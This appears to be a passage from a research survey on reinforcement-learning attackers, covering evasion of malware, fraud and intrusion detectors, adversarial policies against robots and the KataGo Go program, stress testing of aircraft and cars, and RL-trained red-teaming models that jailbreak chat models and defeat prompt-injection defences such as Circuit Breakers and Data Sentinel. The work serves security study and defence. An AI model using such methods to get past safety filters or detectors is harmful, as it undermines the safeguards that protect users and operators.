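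AdvDroidZero did worse with the longer list of edits, falling from 51.8% to 34.7%, apparently because its search was ineffective with so many choices. McFadden and colleagues therefore ran it with the shorter list in the main comparison, the one exception to their rule that all attacks use the same edits.

In a review of 66 papers on deep RL in security, McFadden and colleagues found that 15 did not clearly show that the agent improved on what was achievable in the environment without it, and another 18 showed this only in part. Six of the 15 acknowledged the problem but didn't investigate it. McFadden and colleagues recommend testing random actions and giving every competing method the same information and edits.

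They followed this advice in an experiment with AutoRobust, in which an agent edits a record of what a malicious program did on an isolated test machine. Over 20 training runs, agents could do better than random edits, but random edits alone achieved a large part of the agents' performance. Agents that saw the detector's internal state were not reliably better than agents that didn't. Of the 66 papers, 38 reported no repeated training runs, so a small advantage over random actions in one of them could be luck.

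### Policies and finished samples on other detectors

An attacker with a surrogate can prepare a disguised app that fools the surrogate and send that app to the target, or take the learned policy and let it respond to the target's outputs. McFadden and colleagues compared the two methods using the same agents and surrogates.

| Difference between surrogate and target | Policy succeeds | Finished app succeeds |
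|---|---|---|
| Training apps only | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Also the training year | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Detector design | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Feature set | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Design, features and year | 73.0% | 41.3% |
| Average over all 1,764 pairs | 78.8% | 43.3% |

The policy's success fell more when the target used different features from the training model than when it had a different design. If the target doesn't use the features that a fragment adds, the agent's edit can't change the target's decision. Conversely, a policy trained with the smallest feature set never learned about many of the edits that would affect a target with more features.

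The comparison favors the policy, because it gets up to twenty queries per app while the finished app gets one attempt. On average, the policy overtook the finished apps within three queries. Allowing the other attacker to submit twenty different finished apps would better show how much the policy's adaptability matters. An attacker who expects to lose their account after one detection would have less reason to prefer the policy.

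### Hardening a detector

REPLICANT can also supply examples for adversarial training. In each of 15 rounds, McFadden and colleagues trained a new agent against the current detector, collected every evasive sample it produced while learning, and retrained the detector on those samples. The agents had white-box access because a detector's owner can inspect its own model. With a fixed training budget, new evasive samples nearly ran out after five rounds, so the researchers doubled the number of policy updates every five rounds. Without this change, the shortage could have looked like robustness in the detector.

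After 15 rounds of training the detectors on REPLICANT's samples, REPLICANT succeeded in 9.9% of cases on average and APG in 16.3%. When APG produced the training samples instead, REPLICANT still succeeded in 62.4% of cases and APG in 35.6%. REPLICANT's samples gave the detectors a wider range of attacks to train on, because an agent that is still learning tries many combinations of fragments, while APG's greedy method tends to reuse a small group of them.

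Although the averages were below 17%, APG still succeeded in 51.2% of cases against one of the neural networks. Hardening also made the detectors less accurate on unmodified apps in the first month of testing. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 80.4 to 74.8, and one linear model's score fell from 78.7 to 60.8.

The protection also depended closely on the edits used in training. In another experiment, the researchers hardened the detectors using only half of the capability set. An attacker restricted to the same half succeeded in 8.7% of cases, but REPLICANT succeeded in 91.3% when it could use the full set. Reports of attack success rates against a hardened detector should therefore describe the edits available to the attacker, because a threat model that assumes too few edits can make a weak detector look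 safe.

Apps also change over time, so operators retrain detectors on new ones. McFadden and colleagues simulated this by adding 400 newly labelled apps each month. When applied to hardened detectors, these updates improved accuracy on later apps but raised a white-box attacker's success rate to 19.4%. Adding fresh evasive samples to each update kept that rate at 0.6%. However, these attackers used fixed policies from the original training period. Against hardened detectors without monthly updates, they succeeded in only 0.1% of cases, compared with 9.9% in the main hardening experiment. The 0.6% is therefore evidence of protection against an old policy, and an attacker that retrained after each update might do much better.

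### Card fraud

A payment doesn't have to keep running like a program, so an attacker can choose values such as the amount freely. The difficulty is that the detector also considers information the attacker can't see or change. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, divide a transaction into three parts:

$$x = (x_c,\; x_k,\; x_u)$$

The attacker controls the payment features $x_c$. It knows the features $x_k$, such as fixed details of the card, but can't change them, and it doesn't know the features $x_u$, such as statistics calculated from earlier payments. It may know in general how the detector builds its features, but it has no access to the model's weights, training data or scores. It learns only whether the system accepts or blocks the payment.

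Each episode is one payment. The agent sees $x_k$, picks $x_c$ and receives a reward of 1 if the system accepts the payment and 0 if it blocks it. PPO learns the average value of each controllable feature and how the features should vary together. Every query is an attempted fraud in which the attacker can lose a card, so the agent has no risk-free training period. Lunghi and colleagues therefore count all the early failures in the success rate.

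Their baseline, mimicry, draws the controllable values from a statistical model of genuine payments. It needs a sample of such payments, which the RL agent does without. The researchers tested both attacks on random forests and neural networks that they had trained themselves, together with a rule that rejects extreme values. These are some of the results, as percentages of payments accepted:

| Data and detector | Attacker's control | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
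|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | All features | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated, random forest | Card and terminal histories hidden | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | All features | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, neural network | Card and terminal histories hidden | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real payments, random forest | 25% of features fixed, 50% hidden | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
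| Real payments, neural network | 25% of features fixed, 50% hidden | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

Reinforcement learning helped the attacker far more against neural networks than against random forests. In both simulated cases with hidden histories, the best mimicry attack drew values at random from the range it had seen in genuine payments. The agent beat this attack by two percentage points against the forest and by 64 against the network. The two detectors had caught almost the same share of ordinary fraud (82% and 81%), so an operator could not have predicted the difference from those rates.

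The early failures matter to a criminal with few cards. When the attacker controlled all the features of the simulated payments, the agent got about 45 of its first 300 payments past the random forest, compared with about 258 for mimicry. The agent caught up later, as its average of 75% over 4,000 payments implies a success rate of about 88% after the first 1,000. But it lost around 630 of those first 1,000 payments, and possibly as many cards. In this case, a criminal with a sample of genuine payments would do better to start with mimicry.

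The experiments probably overstate the threat to a real bank in some respects. Lunghi and colleagues balanced genuine and fraudulent payments in their data, whereas real fraud is rare. They kept the detector fixed through 4,000 attempts, although they note that operators update real ones. They also treated each payment as a separate episode, so earlier frauds did not affect the card and terminal histories. A real system could be more likely to flag a payment after blocking hundreds at the same terminal.

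### Network traffic

An attacker evading a network intrusion detector can adjust the timing of packets almost continuously, as a fraudster adjusts an amount, but the traffic must still work, as malware must. Liu and colleagues built NetMasquerade, a traffic agent that learns only from whether the detector passes or drops its packets.

This access is realistic if the system blocks traffic automatically and the attacker can tell which packets got through. Many intrusion detectors only alert an analyst, who may respond hours later or not at all. The attacker then gets no immediate label and would have to train on a surrogate.

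Slowing a flood of traffic can make it harmless, so evaluators should report the attack's remaining strength alongside the evasion rate. Comparing the learned policy with random delays and dummy packets, under the same limits on edits, would show how much of the evasion came from learning.

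## Game-playing and control policies

An attacker can choose the file or payment that a detector receives. A program that plays a game or steers a vehicle observes a world it shares with others, and most attackers can affect its input only by acting in that world. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a pedestrian can change a self-driving car's camera image by stepping into the road, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

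Most earlier attacks on RL-trained agents were perturbation attacks, which assume that the attacker can edit the input directly. The target receives $o_t + \delta_t$ in place of its true observation $o_t$. In PA-AD, an attack described in *CIVA* (2026), RL trains a policy with parameters $\phi$ to choose the change $\delta_t$. If $r_t$ is the target's reward, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

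An attacker in a shared world has no $\delta_t$ to choose. It takes an action $a_\alpha$, the target takes an action $a_\nu$, and the target then observes the resulting state through its own sensors:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad o_{t+1} = O(s_{t+1})$$

The rules of the game or the laws of physics limit what the attacker can do, in place of the bound $\epsilon$. A policy trained to exploit a target in this way is called an adversarial policy. The attacker only needs to play the game or be on the same road as the target, whereas a perturbation attack requires access to the sensor or to the connection behind it. Some attacks require even more control. The adversary in *When Actions Disappear* (2026) deletes legal moves from a card-playing agent's options, which only someone who controls the game software could do. In one small poker game, this did 2.3 times as much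 damage as random deletion.

### Contests between simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues were the first to demonstrate adversarial policies in zero-sum games. They avoided cooperative tasks such as driving because even an ideal driver may be exploitable. Their games were a football penalty kick, a race where a runner must get past a blocker, and sumo wrestling between two-legged or four-legged robots.

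Other researchers had trained the targets for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps through self-play, in which an agent practises against versions of itself or of its usual opponent. The attacker trained against a frozen target for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker could observe the target's actions but not its weights, and it received a reward only at the end of each contest.

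As the blocker in the race, the attacker won 86% of contests, compared with 47% for an ordinary trained blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner by replacing its view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the attacker 99% of the time. Against the ordinary blocker, blinding had the opposite effect, raising the blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. The attacker therefore won by influencing what the runner saw, not by physically interfering with it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result, because blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of races. In the penalty contest, however, such opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so part of the attacker's success there may have come from unfamiliarity alone.

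The attack worked less well in sumo, where an attacker that falls over loses at once. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of contests, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45%, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack did poorly against the four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a target is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of its input (24 numbers for the two-legged robots and 15 for the four-legged ones). The comparison is weak evidence for this explanation because the two kinds of robot also differ in balance and movement.

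Training the runner against the attacker reduced the attacker's win rate to about 10%. New attackers trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping it up.

### The attack on KataGo

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so a better player might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search that explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits per move.

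The attacker had gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's frozen network on any position but couldn't read the weights, although anyone can download them. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker with a version of KataGo's training method in which it played against KataGo instead of itself, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during its search. The attacker began with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so it first played older versions of KataGo and then versions with more search. Yin and colleagues used a series of easier targets to solve the same problem in their work on prompt injection.

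The first attack got KataGo to pass too early. The attacker left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. The attacker passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo received no points for that territory under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

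Repeating the training against the patched version of KataGo produced the cyclic attack. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The results below are for attackers using 600 search visits per move.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
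| Patched | No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures come from few games, and the 72% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

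Training the cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), which Wang and colleagues estimated at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later revised the estimate for KataGo, reducing the share to 10%. The cyclic attacker still took far more training than the eight hours that Gleave and colleagues needed.

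The learned policy transferred badly to other Go programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it is very unlikely to have won these games by playing well.

People transferred the attack much more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games, without computer assistance. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. A threat model for a closed product should therefore include an attacker who trains against an open one and then carries out the attack by hand.

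### Why average strength was not enough

Ratings measure how a program does against a range of opponents. If $W(\nu, \mu)$ is the probability that program $\nu$ beats opponent $\mu$, and $D$ is the distribution of opponents, the average and worst-case performances are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim D}\big[W(\nu, \mu)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\mu} W(\nu, \mu)$$

The average can be close to 1 while the minimum is close to 0 if the opponents who beat the program are rare in $D$. In self-play, $D$ consists of versions of the program itself, so a weakness the program never learns to exploit has little effect on training. An idealised form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent can exploit the program, but real training may stop well short of it.

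Rating players on a single scale also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Here the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats human professionals, but amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues used this cycle to distinguish an attack from ordinary strong play. Without this check, anyone who trained a stronger Go program would appear to have found a vulnerability.

In most games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captured the ring, which suggests that it misjudged the position. More search lowered the attacker's win rate but did not remove the problem. One likely reason is that the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it may not detect the danger until the capture is only a few moves away.

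A program's exploitability is the gap between what perfect play would secure and the program's worst result. If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play secures at least half the points, so if an attacker wins 97% of games, the program's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. A failed attack does not establish an upper limit on exploitability, because a better attacker might succeed.

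### Three defences and new attackers

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker's win rate gradually fell, and the attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version, even when that version used just 32 visits per move. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits per move.

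Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo, which had received more of this training, and two other defences. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network learned a local rule for whether a group was safe, and that the rule failed on large rings.

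The table gives the results of attackers trained against each defended program. Compute is the attacker's total as a share of the target's, including the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Defended program | Attack | Attacker's wins (target's visits) | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
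| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, continuing the series | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. The other attacks are variations on the ring. An amateur can defend against them almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker closes in.

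The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds of hardening, the separately trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. The attacker that continued the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so an evaluator who had run only the separately trained attacker, with plenty of search for KataGo, would have wrongly called the defence a success. The hardening also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the version from before the hardening beat the hardened one in 66% of games.

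The compute column overstates the compute needed to adapt an existing attacker. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took 3,671 GPU-days to train, but 3,378 of those went into its predecessor. Adapting the predecessor took about 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train that version of KataGo. The 467% for the vision transformer is also misleading, because adapting the old attacker took about 409 GPU-days and the vision transformer itself had only 563 GPU-days of training, about a fortieth of the original KataGo's.

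A cyclic attack also beat the transformer, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a mixture of convolutional and transformer networks against the cyclic attacker. Tseng and colleagues describe the mixture as more robust but still vulnerable.

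Defending against any one fixed attacker took little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, if someone finds a way to produce varied attacks using less compute. They also propose defences that update during play, so that attackers would no longer have a frozen target to train against, as all of these did.

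Searching for weaknesses without RL may take less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for a varied set of situations in which a game-playing agent does badly, without training an attacker or using gradients. A developer could use these situations as additional training data. MADRID doesn't replace a trained attacker in a security test, because a real opponent would still have to steer the game into those situations.

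### Stress tests for aircraft and cars

Most dangers to an aircraft or a car come from bad luck, such as a gust of wind, a noisy sensor or another driver's mistake. Adaptive stress testing uses RL to search a simulator for the combination of such events that is most likely to end in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, call the events disturbances. If $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability density of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, and $E$ is the set of failure states, the search solves

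$$\max_{x_0, \ldots, x_{T-1}}\; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

An RL agent adds up rewards, so Lee and colleagues use logarithms to turn the product into a sum:

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the simulation ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ measures how close the simulation came to a failure, so the agent can learn from it before causing any failures. All failures earn the same $R_E$, so the agent's total reward ranks them by likelihood. If $R_E$ is too small, the agent earns more by choosing ordinary events that cause no failure.

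Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the agent controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following the system's advice. It found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, in 18 encounters. In some, the aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds the pilots took to respond. In others, one aircraft was turning unusually fast, or a pilot first flew against the advice. The researchers reported the failures to the development team.

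The 18% is not an accident rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision and the agent then chose whatever made one more likely. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters. In two large sets of simulated encounters with randomly drawn events, a later version of ACAS X had about 2 near collisions per 10,000 encounters in one set and 4 in the other, which was 17% to 20% fewer than the system it replaced.

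A variant of the method compares a new system with an old one. It runs both in parallel simulators with the same random seeds and rewards the agent when only the new system fails. A developer can use it to check whether an update has introduced faults.

In the aircraft tests, a tree search started over for each encounter and produced no reusable policy. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) instead trained a neural-network policy in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* and compared it with tree search in a simulation of a car approaching a crosswalk. The agent controlled the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors, and rewards closer to zero meant more ordinary behaviour.

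| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search / policy | Reward, tree search / policy |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, near the road | 491 million / 0.8 million | −131 / −62 |
| One pedestrian, further back | 1.85 million / 0.8 million | −38 / −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion / 1 million | −161 / −52 |

The trained policy found more likely collisions than tree search in all three scenarios. It needed less than 1% as many simulator steps in the first and third scenarios but 43% as many in the second, so the claim of less than 1% holds for only two of the three. Koren and colleagues also multiplied the average step count for tree search by 100 to allow for the repeated runs a tester would want. A single tree search run in the second scenario found a collision in about 18,500 steps, far fewer than the policy needed, but the collision was less likely than the policy's.

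Two of the three collisions were the pedestrian's fault and gave the car's designers nothing to fix. In the second scenario, the car ignored a pedestrian walking steadily towards the road, because its software considered only people already in the road. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but this requires a formal definition of blame.

Engineers have since used stress testing on other systems. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020), the method found more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline methods did. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships' systems.

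### What the likelihood term changes

A malicious opponent and a stress test can use the same simulator and the same RL algorithm, but they solve different problems. The opponent looks for a policy $\pi_\alpha$ that makes failure as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\; P\big(s_T \in E \mid \pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu\big)$$

The likelihood $p(x \mid s)$ does not appear here because an opponent chooses its own actions. Suppose one pedestrian in a billion would turn and run at a passing car. A stress test would rank the resulting collision far below others and probably never report it. But someone who wants to cause a collision, or just to make the car brake, can choose to run at the car, however rarely other pedestrians do so.

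The permitted actions also differ. Koren and colleagues' agent moves every pedestrian and controls the sensor noise, which no malicious pedestrian could do, but it is penalized for every unusual event. Passing one kind of test therefore does not show that a system would pass the other.

The results of a stress test also depend on its model of ordinary behaviour. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average, whatever the car does, and a different model could change the ranking of collisions. Even with a perfect model, the most likely path to failure doesn't give the total risk, because thousands of less likely paths may together have a higher probability.

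*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains two policies against each other, a driving agent and an adversary that controls surrounding traffic. It limits how far the adversary's behaviour may depart from a reference distribution. With a very tight limit, the adversary could do little more than reproduce the reference behaviour, and without one it would be an ordinary malicious opponent. The paper's analysis shows that the training converges to an equilibrium under idealised conditions.

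## Chat models and the filters around them

A chat model accepts almost any text, so its attacker has too many possible actions to list, unlike an attacker in Go, which is limited to one legal move at a time. The usual solution is to use a language model as the attacker. It can already write fluent text, so RL only has to shift its output towards text that makes the target misbehave.

One round of training has four steps:

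1. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting the target to write malware, and writes a prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores the reply.
4. An RL algorithm, now often GRPO, changes the attacker's weights so that high-scoring prompts become more likely.

In MDP terms, the state is the attacker's goal and the conversation so far, and each action is a whole message. If the attacker can send only one message, the episode lasts one step.

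*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of this loop. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A large language model turns a plain description of each goal into scoring instructions for the judge, so the tester doesn't need a ready-made classifier for every kind of harm. The reward is low for output with no usable prompt, slightly higher for a prompt that fails, and high for one that succeeds. Training made the small open model Qwen3-8B a more effective attacker, even on goals it had not seen in training. The researchers measured success on those unseen goals with separate detectors, so the improvement can't come only from exploiting errors in the training judge.

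### Why attackers repeat themselves

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They tried to get offensive replies from a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Another copy of Gopher wrote the questions. A smaller model estimated the probability $r$ that a reply was offensive, and the reward was $-\log(1-r)$.

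Before any training, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. RL raised this to over 40%, but the trained attacker kept rewording one successful hypothetical question, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

This collapse follows from the objective. An attacker maximizes its expected reward by always sending its best prompt, and finding a second prompt that works equally well does not increase that reward. Training also makes a prompt that happens to succeed early more probable, so the attacker samples it more often and has fewer chances to discover others.

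Perez and colleagues tried to limit the collapse with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the attacker's distribution of text has moved from where it started. The penalty had weight $\alpha$ and the RL objective had weight $1-\alpha$. If training found the exact optimum, the attacker would write question $x$ with probability

$$p^*(x) \;\propto\; p_0(x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, R(x)\Big)$$

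where $p_0$ is the starting distribution and $R(x)$ the expected reward. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two questions, one with $r = 0.99$ and the other with $r = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the optimal attacker writes the first about 350 times as often as the second. At $\alpha = 0.3$, it does so about 9,200 times as often. Real training only approximates this, but the experiments showed the same sensitivity. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human testers, while $\alpha = 0.3$ produced the attacker that repeated one word.

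A lack of variety in a trained attacker's prompts matters more to a developer than to a criminal, who may need only one reliable prompt. Fixing the one failure that the attacker keeps finding leaves all the others in place, and a model trained on the attacker's prompts learns to resist only those.

### Rewards for variety

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split red teaming into two steps. First, a language model generates many different goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal, sees its earlier attempts, and receives a higher reward for an attempt that differs from them.

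The difficulty is to measure difference in a useful way. An embedding $\phi(p)$ represents a prompt as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Two attempts at the same goal will always look similar because they share a subject. Beutel and colleagues therefore remove the part of the embedding that the goals can explain. If $P$ projects onto the directions in which the goals vary, then

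$$\phi_{\text{style}}(p) = \phi(p) - \phi(p)P, \qquad R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t < T}\, \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

The second formula rewards attempt $p_T$ for its distance from the most similar earlier attempt. The researchers multiply this by the reward for success, so an original prompt that fails receives little reward.

The attackers were models the size of GPT-3.5, trained against GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, higher diversity scores mean more varied prompts. The results are averages over ten attempts per goal.

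| Attacker | Success | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without RL | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| RL, rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| RL with an earlier novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| RL with separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, over several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The diversity rewards seem to reduce effectiveness only slightly, but "success" here means only that OpenAI's moderation system flagged the reply. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply met the assigned goal, the success rate was 15% for the attacker with separate goals and 3% for both versions that made several attempts. Most of the time, the attackers had obtained a harmful reply but not the one they were assigned to get. This problem did not arise in a second experiment, on prompt injection,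 where success was measured only by the goal's own test. The attackers trained over several attempts succeeded 35% to 42% of the time in that experiment, compared with 2% without RL.

*CoFiBreak*, by Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), shows that an ordinary embedding reflects a prompt's goal much more than its strategy. With one embedding model, prompts with the same goal but different strategies had an average similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.35 for prompts with the same strategy but different goals. An attacker rewarded for plain distance between embeddings would therefore receive little reward for inventing a new strategy.

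Song and colleagues also remove the goal from the embedding, and they add a reward for strategies that the rest of a GRPO group neglects. A judge labels the strategies in each message. For an attack that uses a single strategy $k$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{strat}} = -\log \bar p_k$$

where $\bar p_k$ is that strategy's average share across the group's successful attacks. If one strategy makes up 90% of the group and another 10%, an attack that uses the common one earns 0.11 and an attack that uses the rare one earns 2.30. Attacks below a threshold of effectiveness get no credit for variety. The trained attacker's diversity score was 2.1 times that of the baseline that came closest to it in effectiveness.

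Rewarding new strategies addresses a lack of variety in attacks that general remedies for repetitive RL models did not solve. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried two methods that keep an attacker's choice of words unpredictable. One increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. A model can word the same trick in thousands of ways, so unpredictable wording doesn't guarantee varied attacks.

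### What the training adds

A prompted language model can attack without any RL, so it serves as the baseline here, as random edits do for malware. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested attackers before and after training, with the same instructions, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was also the training target. AdvBench and HarmBench are standard collections of harmful requests.

| Attacker | AdvBench, before / after | HarmBench, before / after |
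|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one message | 16% / 73% | 29% / 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, up to five messages | 28% / 90% | 37% / 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one message | 23% / 79% | 33% / 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, up to five messages | 59% / 90% | 60% / 91% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, one message | 0% / 79% | 0.5% / 71% |

Training helped these attackers far more than it helped the early malware agent, whose results were close to those of random edits. It helped least with the attacker that was strongest before training, which already succeeded in about 60% of cases by holding a conversation. The reasoning model started near zero because it recognised the task as harmful and held back, but training overcame this within about ten steps.

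Removing an attacker model's safety training is not a substitute for training it with RL. One version of Qwen2.5-14B that no longer refused requests succeeded in 53% of AdvBench cases and 55% of HarmBench cases over several messages, slightly less than the ordinary model before RL. A model that is willing to attack is not necessarily good at it, so testing with an uncensored model is likely to understate what an RL-trained attacker could do.

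Researchers train conversational attackers in two ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues train an attacker that reads each reply before writing its next message. A judge scores every turn, so the attacker learns which message helped. Song and colleagues train an attacker that writes all its messages in advance. It can't respond to a refusal, but it is fast. Comparable trained attackers write an attack in 0.03 to 0.21 seconds on their own hardware, while methods that repeatedly prompt a commercial model take 2.6 to 3.6 seconds.

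### Twelve defences under attack

So far the targets have had only their own safety training. *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study by Nasr and colleagues that broke most of 12 published defences, covers the additional protections that developers put in and around a model. These fall into four groups:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a protective prompt that an optimiser has tuned against known attacks.
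- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that try to recognise an attack.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs the model again with a different request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions as before.

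For each defence, the researchers picked whichever of their four methods (gradient descent, RL, search or people) they thought most likely to work, so RL produced the results for only four of the 12 defences.

In the RL attack, a session has five rounds. In each round, the attacker sends a candidate, sees the response and its score, and reflects on both before writing the next candidate. Only the best of the five scores counts. The attacker runs 32 sessions for each test case, and GRPO then updates its weights. Each pass through the set therefore produces 160 candidates per case.

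| Defence | Attacker's task | Result with RL |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Get harmful answers to HarmBench requests | 98% (96% with the gradient method) |
| Circuit Breakers | Get harmful answers to HarmBench requests | 100% |
| StruQ | Make the model produce a chosen phrase | Succeeded in every case |
| Data Sentinel | Pass the check and make the model do a different task | Passed every time, with over 80% accuracy on the different task |

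Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, including some designed to adapt to it. The RL attacker also failed at first, so a tester who stopped early would have confirmed their claim. Partway through training, the attacker found a few candidates that partly worked, and then it improved quickly.

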